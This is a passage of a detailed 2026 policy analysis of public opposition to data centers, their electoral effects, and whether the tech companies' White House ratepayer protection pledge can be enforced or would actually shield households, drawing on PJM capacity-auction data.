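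State polls also show the shift. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters who said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. In Marquette University's polls of Wisconsin voters, the share who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55 to 70 percent.

A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, reported by Lundry, counts against Green's claim that opposition to data centers isn't NIMBYism. Voters split 40 percent to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. This suggests that at least some people accept that data centers are needed but want them built elsewhere. Their objections can still be reasonable, since noise, water use and lost farmland are local problems.

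The polls are less clear about how much electricity bills matter. In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Only about one in five mentioned economic harms of any kind, including higher utility bills. In Gallup's March survey, 73 percent of people who worried about the affordability and availability of energy opposed data centers, compared with 65 percent of people who didn't. The gap was much larger for concern about the environment, 78 percent to 52.

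By the autumn, bills seemed to matter more. In late October, TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationwide in a poll paid for by OpenAI. Higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centers, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent. University of Houston researchers found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Lundry cites both polls, which asked different questions from Gallup's. That may explain some of the change, and by then voters had also heard months of campaign advertising about power prices.

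Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown. In September, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41 percent a year earlier. The pledge contains no commitments on water, noise or land, so many opponents would still have the objections they gave Gallup even if the companies kept it perfectly.

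### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Green wrote that communities were organizing against data centers and filling public meetings. The most widely quoted count of affected projects comes from Data Center Watch, which is run by the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports its finding that developers delayed or canceled at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, about as much disruption as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, across 49 states, at the end of March.

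The total of 75 includes both cancelled projects and delayed ones, which may still go ahead. It is also hard to tell what stopped a project. Data Center Watch acknowledges that developers also struggle with regulations, an aging grid and a shortage of available power. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data center after residents protested and petitioned against it. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Local opposition may have contributed to the decision, but it is unclear from the company's explanation how much.

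The industry kept growing. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026), companies had about 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in April, in addition to the 4,000 already running. The 75 affected projects equal 2.5 percent of 3,000, but they were large, averaging more than $1.7 billion each. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, reported in August that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers during the year.

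### The elections of November 2025

Green pointed to three Democratic victories in November 2025 as evidence that the issue of data centers could win votes. Abigail Spanberger became governor of Virginia after arguing that data centers should "pay their own way and their fair share". John McAuliff narrowly beat a Republican incumbent in Virginia's 30th House district, and said voters had raised data centers with him more than any other issue. In Georgia, Democrats won seats on the state's utility commission after campaigning against rising rates, which they blamed on data centers.

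These races show that a candidate could criticize data centers and win, but they are weak evidence that the criticism was the reason they won. Green chose three successes from a good year for Democrats and didn't compare them with races where Democrats ignored the subject. The account of what McAuliff's voters cared about comes from McAuliff himself. Georgia may be the best of the three examples because the commission's work is so closely tied to power bills, but voters there could have been angry about their rates without blaming data centers.

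### Did data centers move votes in the 2026 midterms?

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were a much larger test. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centers. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one. Abdul El-Sayed, one of the few Democrats Green had praised for a strong stance, won Michigan's Senate seat.

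The clearest results came from places where people voted on data centers directly. Lundry followed 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77 percent of the vote. (Other reports count 41 measures, with one or two losses.) In Wilmington, Ohio, voters chose by about 80 percent to overturn four rezonings the city council had approved for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The one defeat in Lundry's count was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the proposal would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects and didn't mention data centers.

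But only about 260,000 people voted on these measures, and they didn't live in typical places, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where a data center is already in dispute. In Wilmington, residents had collected signatures to force the vote.

Whether data centers changed votes for Congress is much harder to establish, and the surveys seem to conflict. In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial." But only 3 percent of respondents in the TrueDot.ai survey named data centers as the most important issue, ranking them 14th out of 15.

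All of these can be true, because a voter can care about many things at once. In the NBC poll, 90 percent also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. Question wording also affects the results. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Lundry concludes that data centers were a real issue but not the main one, and that people voted against them locally because they were the most visible part of a rising cost of living.

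Even the lower figure doesn't mean that a third of voters switched parties. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers could truthfully say the issue influenced her vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. That counts against Green's prediction that the issue would draw voters across party lines, although a small number of such voters could decide a close race.

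Comparisons between candidates give mixed results. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported data centers were the most likely to lose. These lawmakers might have lost anyway if most of them were Republicans. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an analysis of advertising in which Democrats whose ads featured data centers did worse than Democrats whose ads didn't.

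Reason suggests this happened because Republicans had turned against data centers too, leaving Democrats with less to distinguish them. Or Democrats may have run these advertisements mostly in places that were hard for them to win. Neither comparison can separate the effect of a candidate's position from the effect of where the candidate ran.

The Ohio Senate race shows the difficulty. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost his seat in 2024, ran advertisements calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". An August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) reported on election night that Brown led by 48.6 percent to 46.5 with 87 percent of the vote counted, and that affordability and data centers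 had featured heavily in the campaign. Brown's final margin was about five points, according to Lundry.

Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points two years earlier, so Brown's win was a large shift toward the Democrats. Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, interviewed David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, who thought before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, which suggests a national swing, though data centers were an issue in some of those states as well. Data centers could have decided a race this close, but a swing that was happening anyway could have produced much the same result.

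Green's advice holds up better as a warning about what not to do. By November, few successful candidates were defending data centers. In the 34 governors' races the Associated Press had called, Data Center Watch found that 32 winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported a ban or moratorium. Green's fear that Republicans might outflank Democrats also came true in at least one race. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley initially opposed any moratorium but came out in favor of one under pressure from his Republican opponent, ABC News reports, and he went on to win.

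### Is the opposition organic, and is it really about AI?

Some supporters of data centers believe outsiders created much of the opposition. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of its funding came from abroad. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor who is backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, blamed China. He said he had received tens of thousands of suspicious comments online and claimed that people with links to China were funding the groups that opposed him.

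Rogelberg (2026), in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative*, noted that neither man had offered concrete evidence, and asked Green for his view. Green replied that the antagonism was "real and organic", and that anyone who doubted it should go to a town hall or city council meeting in one of the affected communities. He also thought the theory overstated China's power, because a government that could change American opinion so thoroughly would probably use that power on something more important than data centers.

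By the end of June, weeks after accusing data center opponents of ties to China, O'Leary had apologized and admitted he had no evidence, and several Fox hosts had apologized for broadcasting his claims, according to TechSpot's *Fox apologizes after Mr. Wonderful accuses data center opponents of China ties* (2026). Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched that foreign influence had started the movement, but likely that Chinese media were exploiting an existing division (*China has a growing role in US tech discourse*).

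The opposition is organized. Rogelberg reports that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups. But national organizations can help local campaigns they didn't start, and it is hard to see how they could have produced majorities of 70 or 80 percent in dozens of small towns. Levy offers a simpler explanation for the opposition's spread. Developers need large tracts of land, so they have moved into rural areas, where conservative farmers and ranchers share environmental groups' concerns about water and farmland.

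A more plausible objection is that data centers have become a proxy for AI. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may vote against data centers because they can't vote against AI itself. In a discussion of the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Facts over Fear*, one of the council's researchers agreed that communities should consider data centers separately from AI. He argued that refusing a data center in Michigan won't change how AI develops, and that fear of AI is leading communities to reject data centers that would otherwise seem harmless.

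The Annenberg surveys allow a partial test of this idea. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country was statistically unchanged (42 percent, then 39). If growing fear of AI had caused the growing opposition, the two should have risen together. Annenberg also found that people who used AI often were much more optimistic about it than people who never did, but almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60 percent, compared with 64 percent).

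That is good evidence against the proxy theory as an explanation for the change in 2026. But a steady level of anxiety about AI could still have turned into opposition to data centers once they were in the news. Some opponents also cited fear of AI themselves. Gallup lists it after the use of resources, local quality of life and economic costs, but in the TrueDot survey, harms from AI tied with strain on the grid as the second most common worry about data centers, behind electricity bills.

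Green doesn't entirely reject the idea. His essay concentrated on material harms, but in his June interview with Rogelberg he also mentioned anxiety about losing jobs to AI and dislike of the industry's leaders. He saw "a broader sense of class politics" in the opposition, because communities give up resources while technology companies and billionaires take the benefits. His colleague Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at Michigan, made a similar point after the midterms. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that she thinks data centers give people a tangible way to resist the technology industry's power. The TrueDot survey offers some support for this. More respondents said their vote was affected by a feeling that politicians weren't listening (28 percent) than by the data centers themselves (23 percent).

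Parthasarathy also thinks many Americans are judging data centers from the experience of living near one. That can't be true everywhere, because Data Center Watch found that some campaigns started over a rumor, before any developer had filed a plan. Those residents were reacting to harms they expected, and they may expect a much larger effect on their bills than the average researchers have measured so far.

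## Can anyone make the companies keep the pledge?

Nothing in the pledge lets the White House, a regulator or a customer force a company to keep it. Its promises become binding only when somebody writes them into another document, usually a contract or a tariff that a state commission approves. The Department of Energy, the grid operator PJM and officials in North Carolina have each used the pledge to argue for binding rules.

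### Critics on the left and the right

Green gave this problem one sentence, but other critics have made it their main complaint. Jenna Ruddock, advocacy director at Free Press, which campaigns on media and technology policy, calls the pledge "nonbinding, unenforceable" in *Trump and Big Tech's PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little* (2026). She doubts the companies' sincerity because they lobby in state capitals and sign secrecy agreements with local officials while promising the president to do better.

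Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the pledge "vague and largely meaningless" on the day of the signing. In the center's *Trump’s Voluntary ‘Pledge’ From Big Tech Offers No Real Protection*, he warned that companies could opt out or hide the true effects of their data centers. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, further to the left, called it "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms". Its *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a Pinky Swear* lists audits of energy consumption, fines for noncompliance and public reporting as measures the administration could have included.

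Free-market groups agree. Travis Fisher, of the libertarian Cato Institute, said in July that the pledge had the right goal but not "much force behind it", and he compared it to offering "thoughts and prayers". He made a similar criticism of a House bill on the subject. The American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, also calls the commitments "voluntary and non-binding".

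Higgins wants a requirement that covers every data center, CEPR would rather they not be built, and Fisher wants more competition in the electricity business. Because these critics want such different things, their shared complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, said in the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid’s hardest problems* (2026) that "press conferences don't solve regulatory problems." In his view, nothing takes effect until utilities file signed contracts with regulators, or grid operators file new market rules, and the regulators approve them. He also pointed out that data centers are customers and that utilities "hold the pen" in drafting rates.

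### What an enforceable promise needs

Enforcing a promise requires someone who can tell when a company has broken it and do something about it. That takes a defined obligation, a baseline to measure from, regular reporting, a person or body entitled to complain, and a penalty. The table applies this test to the three commitments that most affect electricity bills.

| Requirement | Supply new power | Pay for grid upgrades | Negotiate separate rates and pay them regardless of use |
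|---|---|---|---|
| Defined obligation | Partial: "full cost", but no definition of "additive" | Partial: "all" upgrades, but only "adequate" network costs | Partial: a duty to pay, but only at rates the company has agreed to |
| Baseline | None: no date after which demand counts as new | None: no method for working out a data center's share | None: no minimum price, contract length or collateral |
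| Reporting | None | None | None |
| Someone entitled to complain | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, until there is a contract or tariff |
| Penalty | None | None | None, until there is a contract or tariff |

The pledge fails most completely on reporting, complaints and penalties, which it doesn't mention. It does better at defining what the companies owe, but some of the wording is very open to interpretation.

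**"New or otherwise additive."** The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* notes that the pledge doesn't define what counts as new generation. Restarted nuclear plants, new gas plants and existing contracts with projects under construction might all qualify. Suppose a technology company contracts for all the output of a half-built 500-megawatt solar farm that the developer would have finished anyway. The company can say it has kept its promise because the plant is new, but the grid has no more power than it would have had without the contract. The pledge also sets no deadline, so a data center could open years before the plant that is supposed to supply it.

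It is also unclear which data centers the commitment covers. Abe Silverman, a Johns Hopkins University researcher quoted by Latitude Media, said it could mean putting ratepayers back where they would have been without the data center boom, or it could exempt data centers that already exist, "with plenty of options in between". Depending on the reading, a company with 3 gigawatts of data centers running, 2 under construction and 1 planned might have promised to supply all 6 gigawatts, the 3 not yet running, or only the 1 still planned.

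**"Adequate network upgrade costs."** The companies promise to pay for "all" the delivery upgrades their data centers require. That is clear enough for a substation that serves only a data center, but harder to apply to shared transmission lines. If a $500 million line serves a data center and also relieves congestion for a nearby city, one person might consider $100 million an adequate contribution and another $400 million. Peskoe warned that there was "a lot of wiggle room" in whether the companies pay all of these costs or only a portion.

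Under the commitment, the payment is meant to keep the expense away from "the ordinary household". That purpose would help to interpret "adequate", but it leaves out shops, farms and factories. The White House has since published a summary of the commitments that omits the word "adequate", though it is in the text that the first seven companies accepted in March.

Regulators haven't settled the question either. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's June order to PJM had failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Peskoe thinks utilities resist reopening the subject partly because they earn a return on the lines they own. If a data center pays for a line directly, the utility often earns less on it.

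The pledge commits companies to "voluntarily negotiate" rates, so a company can negotiate for a year, fail to agree and still have kept its promise. The commitment is firmer once companies agree to a rate, because they must then pay "whether they use the electricity or not". Peskoe considers this perhaps the most achievable part of the pledge, since many utilities already propose contracts of 10 to 15 years. But he says the size of the payment remains an open question.

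The length of the contract matters just as much. Suppose a utility builds a $400 million substation for a data center and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years. If the data center signs a 10-year contract, pays its share every year and then leaves, it has kept its word but paid only $100 million. The utility's other ratepayers must pay the remaining $300 million unless a new customer arrives.

Some people in the industry don't think the companies needed to change anything. The week before the signing, Microsoft's former head of energy, Brian Janous, wrote in a post quoted by Latitude Media that earlier promises of this sort were "meaningless because data centers have been paying their own way from day one". A signatory that agrees with him could keep paying its usual rates and believe it was complying.

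The pledge's general promise, to protect consumers from price hikes "due to" data centers, is even harder to check. Checking it requires knowing what prices would have been without the data centers, and researchers who have studied this disagree on whether data centers raised or lowered prices. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* similarly says that assigning blame for an increase in utility costs "is rarely simple".

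### Why the proclamation doesn't make it law

Trump's proclamation of 4 March does not give the pledge legal force, because it orders nobody to do anything. It invokes the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a particular law. It declares that the pledge carries out national policy but assigns no agency to check on the companies.

A proclamation can have legal force when Congress has authorized the president to act by proclamation. The Antiquities Act of 1906, for instance, lets presidents create national monuments this way. Presidents also use proclamations to mark holidays and awareness weeks, and those bind no one. Publication in the Federal Register makes a proclamation part of the official record but doesn't add to the president's powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills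 because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

No federal law lets the president set retail electricity rates, and the state commissions that approve them don't answer to the White House. FERC can't enforce the pledge either, according to Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm. He said state commissions could put the terms into tariffs or connection agreements, but that "nothing in the pledge requires them to".

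The White House acknowledges on its web page about the pledge that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, doubted it could be enforced because regulators, buyers and sellers determine the price of power. It replies that all of these groups have now made commitments. By August the signatories included 23 governors and many utilities.

This answers part of Peskoe's objection, because utilities draft the tariffs. Governors can also sign bills and, in many states, appoint utility commissioners. But the commissioners decide rate cases, and they must follow state law and the evidence before them. The larger group of signatories still has no way to make any member keep the pledge. After the expansion, Zenkin said in Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* that "real teeth could come from FERC or Congress".

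### What confidential contracts hide

Even a clearly worded promise would be hard to check if outsiders couldn't see the numbers. Ruddock writes that companies such as Google and Microsoft often classify their data centers' energy and water use as trade secrets, and that nondisclosure agreements stop local officials from revealing it.

Her main example is a Meta data center in Louisiana, for which the utility Entergy would need to build more than $3 billion of infrastructure, including three gas plants. Ruddock says Meta failed to disclose key details of how it was financing the project. Financing matters to ratepayers because if a subsidiary with few assets signs a take-or-pay contract and then fails, the utility may not be able to collect unless the parent company has guaranteed the payments.

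A case in Utah shows how a contract can appear to protect other customers even though outsiders can't confirm that it does. In February, Rocky Mountain Power filed redacted testimony with the state's commission about a contract with a large customer. In *Direct Testimony of Ramon J. Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) explains that the utility would subtract the customer's energy payments from the power costs it recovers from everyone else, and concludes that other customers would therefore bear none of the cost.

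That conclusion holds only if the customer pays at least as much as it adds to the utility's power costs. Suppose serving the customer adds $60 million a year. If it pays $60 million, the credit cancels the increase, but if it pays $50 million, the other customers still owe $10 million. One needs to see both the payment and the added cost to tell which is true.

The utility promised to give the commission supporting documents and make all its records available for audit. Confidentiality doesn't necessarily prevent a regulator from finding out whether a customer covers the cost of serving it. Consumer advocates who join a case can also usually see confidential terms if they agree not to disclose them. But the public has to trust the regulator's conclusion, and the pledge doesn't commit the companies to publishing anything that would let people check it.

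PJM has taken a small step toward better reporting. It proposed a registry of all customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, and FERC accepted it on 9 October, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) had argued that better data would help states assess whether companies were building or buying new power as the pledge requires. PJM plans to handle the information under its confidentiality rules, so the registry may help state officials much more than the public. The registry also concerns demand and power supply, so it won't show whether a company's retail rate covers its costs.

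### Attempts to use the pledge before regulators

The pledge could still matter as evidence. Perkins Coie expected it to serve as a benchmark when regulators divide up costs, even for companies that hadn't signed. If a signatory objected to a tariff with high minimum payments, for example, a consumer advocate could ask the company's witness why it had promised the president to pay for power it didn't use. The answer might be embarrassing, but the commission would still need evidence of how much the company costs to serve before it set a rate.

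The utility Duke Energy signed the expanded pledge on 23 July. The same day, North Carolina Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson called on it to make the commitment enforceable through a large-load tariff, according to *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge* (McLaughlin, 2026). "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," said Jackson, who wanted Duke to repeat the pledge in writing to the state's utilities commission.

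Duke replied that it supported the principle and had its own plan for long contracts and financial guarantees. Earlier that week, it had already agreed to join a fast-track process to design new rates for data centers, as part of a proposed settlement of a rate case. That settlement would also raise residential rates by about 9.5 percent over two years, by Jackson's estimate. Jackson could usefully quote the pledge, but Duke negotiated because of the rate case.

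PJM went further and cited the pledge in a formal proposal to FERC. Under PJM (2026), data centers and other large customers that started up after 1 June 2027 would have to be matched with new generating capacity. If they weren't, utilities could cut their power first when supplies ran short. PJM argued that this was consistent with the companies' promise to "build, bring, or buy" what they needed.

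The proposal ran to more than 120 pages, largely because PJM had to write the terms that the pledge lacks. The proposal set a size threshold and a start date, defined new capacity, and required that capacity to clear a PJM auction before it counted. It also included a consequence for companies that brought no new capacity.

PJM would have let customers accept or waive compensation for these cuts. Chilsen, of the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, understood PJM to mean that the pledge created an "obligation" to waive the money (Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). The American Public Power Association wrote only that large customers "could" waive payment consistent with the pledge. The association's reading is safer because the pledge never mentions such payments.

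Howland reported that FERC mostly rejected this plan in October, partly for intruding on the states' jurisdiction. Citing the pledge couldn't solve that problem, because a promise by technology companies doesn't give a grid operator powers that federal law leaves to the states.

That same week, the Department of Energy invoked the pledge in a separate case about PJM's plan to buy extra generating capacity. FERC had recommended that PJM revise how it would divide the cost. The department's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) backed those recommendations and called them consistent with the pledge. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) describes the filing as rare and reports that the department also wanted PJM to track which data center projects were delayed, reduced or canceled, so that PJM could charge the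 customers responsible. The department was asking for binding rules and did not accuse any company of breaking the pledge.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

Consumer protection law offers another possible route. The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The agency has used it against companies that broke promises they had voluntarily made in their privacy policies.

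Lawyers have applied this reasoning to White House pledges before. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Four days later, a legal commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same argument could in principle apply to the electricity pledge, but the case would be harder to win.

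The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. People may choose an app because of its privacy policy, but few choose an electricity supplier because of a promise from Meta, and most can't choose their supplier. The FTC could argue that the pledge influences whether people use a company's other products, but that argument seems weak.

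The loose wording would also help the companies, because it is difficult to prove that a payment wasn't "adequate" or that adding more capacity was "possible". The proclamation's claim that the companies "guarantee" no increase in household costs would be easier to test. But those are Trump's words, and a deception case would normally depend on what the companies themselves had told the public.

It is also unclear who would bring the case. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5, and presidents, including the one promoting the pledge, appoint the FTC's commissioners. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws and are more politically independent. But when Jackson wanted to hold Duke to its promise, he went to the utilities commission.

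### Dependence on federal favor

Perkins Coie concludes that the main ways to enforce the pledge are "reputational and political". The federal government has some leverage over the companies because, as CEPR notes, energy projects can need federal permits if they affect wetlands, waterways or endangered species. CEPR suspects the administration might use its influence to push the companies toward fossil fuels. The administration could also use that influence to make them pay their electricity costs.

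There are several reasons to doubt that denying permits to companies that break the pledge would work well. An agency that reviews a project's effect on wetlands can't normally refuse a permit because the developer underpaid its utility. State and local governments make many of the decisions that matter. The administration also wants data centers built quickly. At the signing, Trump promised to push for faster permits for related energy projects, so blocking a signatory's projects would work against his own policy.

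Political pressure also fades before customers finish paying for the infrastructure. Peskoe points out that customers pay for a transmission line over 20, 30 or even 40 years. When Trump's term ends in January 2029, they will still have decades of payments left on most of the lines utilities are now building for data centers.

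## Would households be protected if every company kept its word?

The companies could keep every promise and still leave households with higher bills. In regions with a capacity market, this would happen if the new power plants they paid for were too small or opened too late. Better enforcement wouldn't prevent this, because the promises themselves don't rule it out.

A hyperscaler's extra demand can raise the price of everybody's power. The White House sums up the pledge as "If a hyperscaler wants the power, they pay for the power", but a company that pays only for its own power doesn't cover the increase for others.

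### How a company can pay its share and still raise bills

Imagine a region whose customers need 100,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity. The auction price is $100 per megawatt-day, so customers pay $10 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand. The grid operator has to accept offers from more expensive plants, which raises the price of all capacity to $300 per megawatt-day.

| Situation | Price per MW-day | Existing customers pay per day | Data centers pay per day |
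|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $100 | $10 million | nothing |
| Data centers arrive without new supply | $300 | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Data centers arrive with enough new supply | $100 | $10 million | $0.5 million, plus any extra cost of the new plants |

Without new supply, the data centers pay for their own capacity at the same price as everyone else. Existing customers pay an extra $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for capacity they were already using. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand pays about $18 more a month. To offset that increase for all existing customers, the data centers would have to pay $4,000 per megawatt-day on top of the $300.

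The commitment to "build, bring, or buy" new power can prevent this cost, though the commitments on grid upgrades and separate rates don't address it. Suppose the companies contract for enough new plants, and those plants are running when the data centers open. Because the contracts cover the plants' costs, the plants' owners can offer capacity cheaply in the auction, and the price stays at $100.

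This is a strength of the pledge, because the owners of existing plants have less reason to build than a technology company, which buys power and gains when the price falls. In the example, a company with 20,000 MW of plants earns $6 million a day at the higher price. If it built another 5,000 MW and the price fell back to $100, it would earn only $2.5 million a day. *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, an American Affairs essay that supports the pledge, argues that fear of lowering their profits holds generating companies back.

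In the example, everyone pays the auction price. In practice, some utilities own power plants and some customers have long-term contracts. If those arrangements covered 40 percent of existing demand, the extra cost would be $12 million a day instead of $20 million.

### What happened in PJM's 2026 auction

PJM is far short of the new supply it needs. On 14 July, PJM (2026) announced the results of its auction for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. The price was $325 per megawatt-day, slightly less than the year before, but only because a FERC-approved cap kept it from rising further. PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 MW, the first time the region as a whole had missed the target. PJM says such a shortage means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

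PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of earlier auctions and simulated results for the last three without the cap.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | no cap | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | no simulation | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
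| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $529.80 in most of the region | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $554.72 in most of the region | $16.4 billion |

In a simulation without the cap, the latest auction cost $13.3 billion more but bought only 77 MW of extra capacity. PJM cautions that it doesn't know how sellers would have changed their offers if there had been no cap. Still, the result suggests that almost nothing was left to buy for 2028, even at a much higher price.

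New plants and expansions of existing ones supplied only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. Total supply rose by about 3,700 MW, but mostly because PJM credited existing plants with more capacity and fewer plants stayed out of the auction. Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy concluded that the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity", according to *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026).

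Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion to data centers. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) also reports that he attributed $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions, or 46 percent of all charges. These sums overstate what customers will pay because they include capacity that some buyers had already secured at other prices.

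The cap also changes what the pledge can achieve. When the price is at the cap, more demand worsens the shortage without raising the price. Similarly, the first few thousand megawatts of new supply would make blackouts less likely but would probably not lower anyone's bill.

A company may also have to build more capacity than its data center uses, because PJM credits a plant only with the output it expects when the risk of a shortage is greatest. Under the rules for the July auction, 5,000 MW of extra peak demand required about 4,700 MW of credited capacity. PJM's benchmark gas plant received credit for 79 percent of its full output, so a company would need about 5,950 MW of such plants. If it built 5,000 MW and thought it had kept its promise, the region would still be 750 MW short of the required credited capacity.

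### Why new supply may come too late

Bowring told Inside Climate News in March that even if everyone carried out the pledge immediately, bills would take at least about two years to respond. Auctions had already set capacity prices until mid-2028, and the July auction has since set them through May 2029. A plant that a company contracts for today can't lower the main auction price that households pay until June 2029, more than three years after the signing.

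A developer can often finish a data center in two or three years, before the power plant that is supposed to supply it. A new gas plant needs a turbine, permits, workers and a grid connection, and the few manufacturers of large gas turbines have backlogs of several years. McDermott's *White House’s “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*, a law firm's analysis, cites estimates that the wait for a grid connection can reach 72 months and that labor shortages have raised some labor costs by 20 percent.

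If the plants in the hypothetical region opened three years after the data centers, existing customers would pay about $22 billion extra in the meantime. The companies would eventually have kept their promise, but the pledge has no provision for refunding those customers.

Customers can even pay for data centers that nobody builds, because PJM buys capacity to meet a forecast. PJM plans a one-time "backstop" purchase, originally about 6,800 MW, to fill the shortage for 2028/2029. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, think the purchase could shrink to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the new forecasts are right, much of the demand that pushed the July auction price to its cap won't exist by 2028. Customers will still owe that price, even though no company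 will have broken a promise.

The backstop also has a timing problem. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives 10 May 2027 as the planned date for the results, less than 13 months before the delivery year begins. Few gas plants could be ready in that time unless construction had already started.

Developers can install batteries more quickly than gas plants, and a data center that cuts its use of the grid during the few most critical hours may need little new capacity. The fifth commitment, to make backup generators available, could help with this. But companies promised it only "whenever possible", so grid operators can't rely on it when they plan. In the July auction, capacity from customers who agreed to cut their use fell by about 300 MW, despite the high price.

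Bowring told Utility Dive that the pledge is impossible to keep under PJM's current rules. He wants to keep data centers out of the main auction by having them contract for their own generation, and having PJM hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. In the example, the existing customers would still pay $100 per megawatt-day even if the data centers' auction cleared at $1,000, which would cost the data centers $5 million a day.

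A separate auction would protect households from the higher capacity price, but not from a shortage if the new plants were late. It would also need help from the states, which decide how a utility divides the cost among its customers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM acknowledged the same weakness in its backstop plan.

### Are data centers or PJM's rules to blame?

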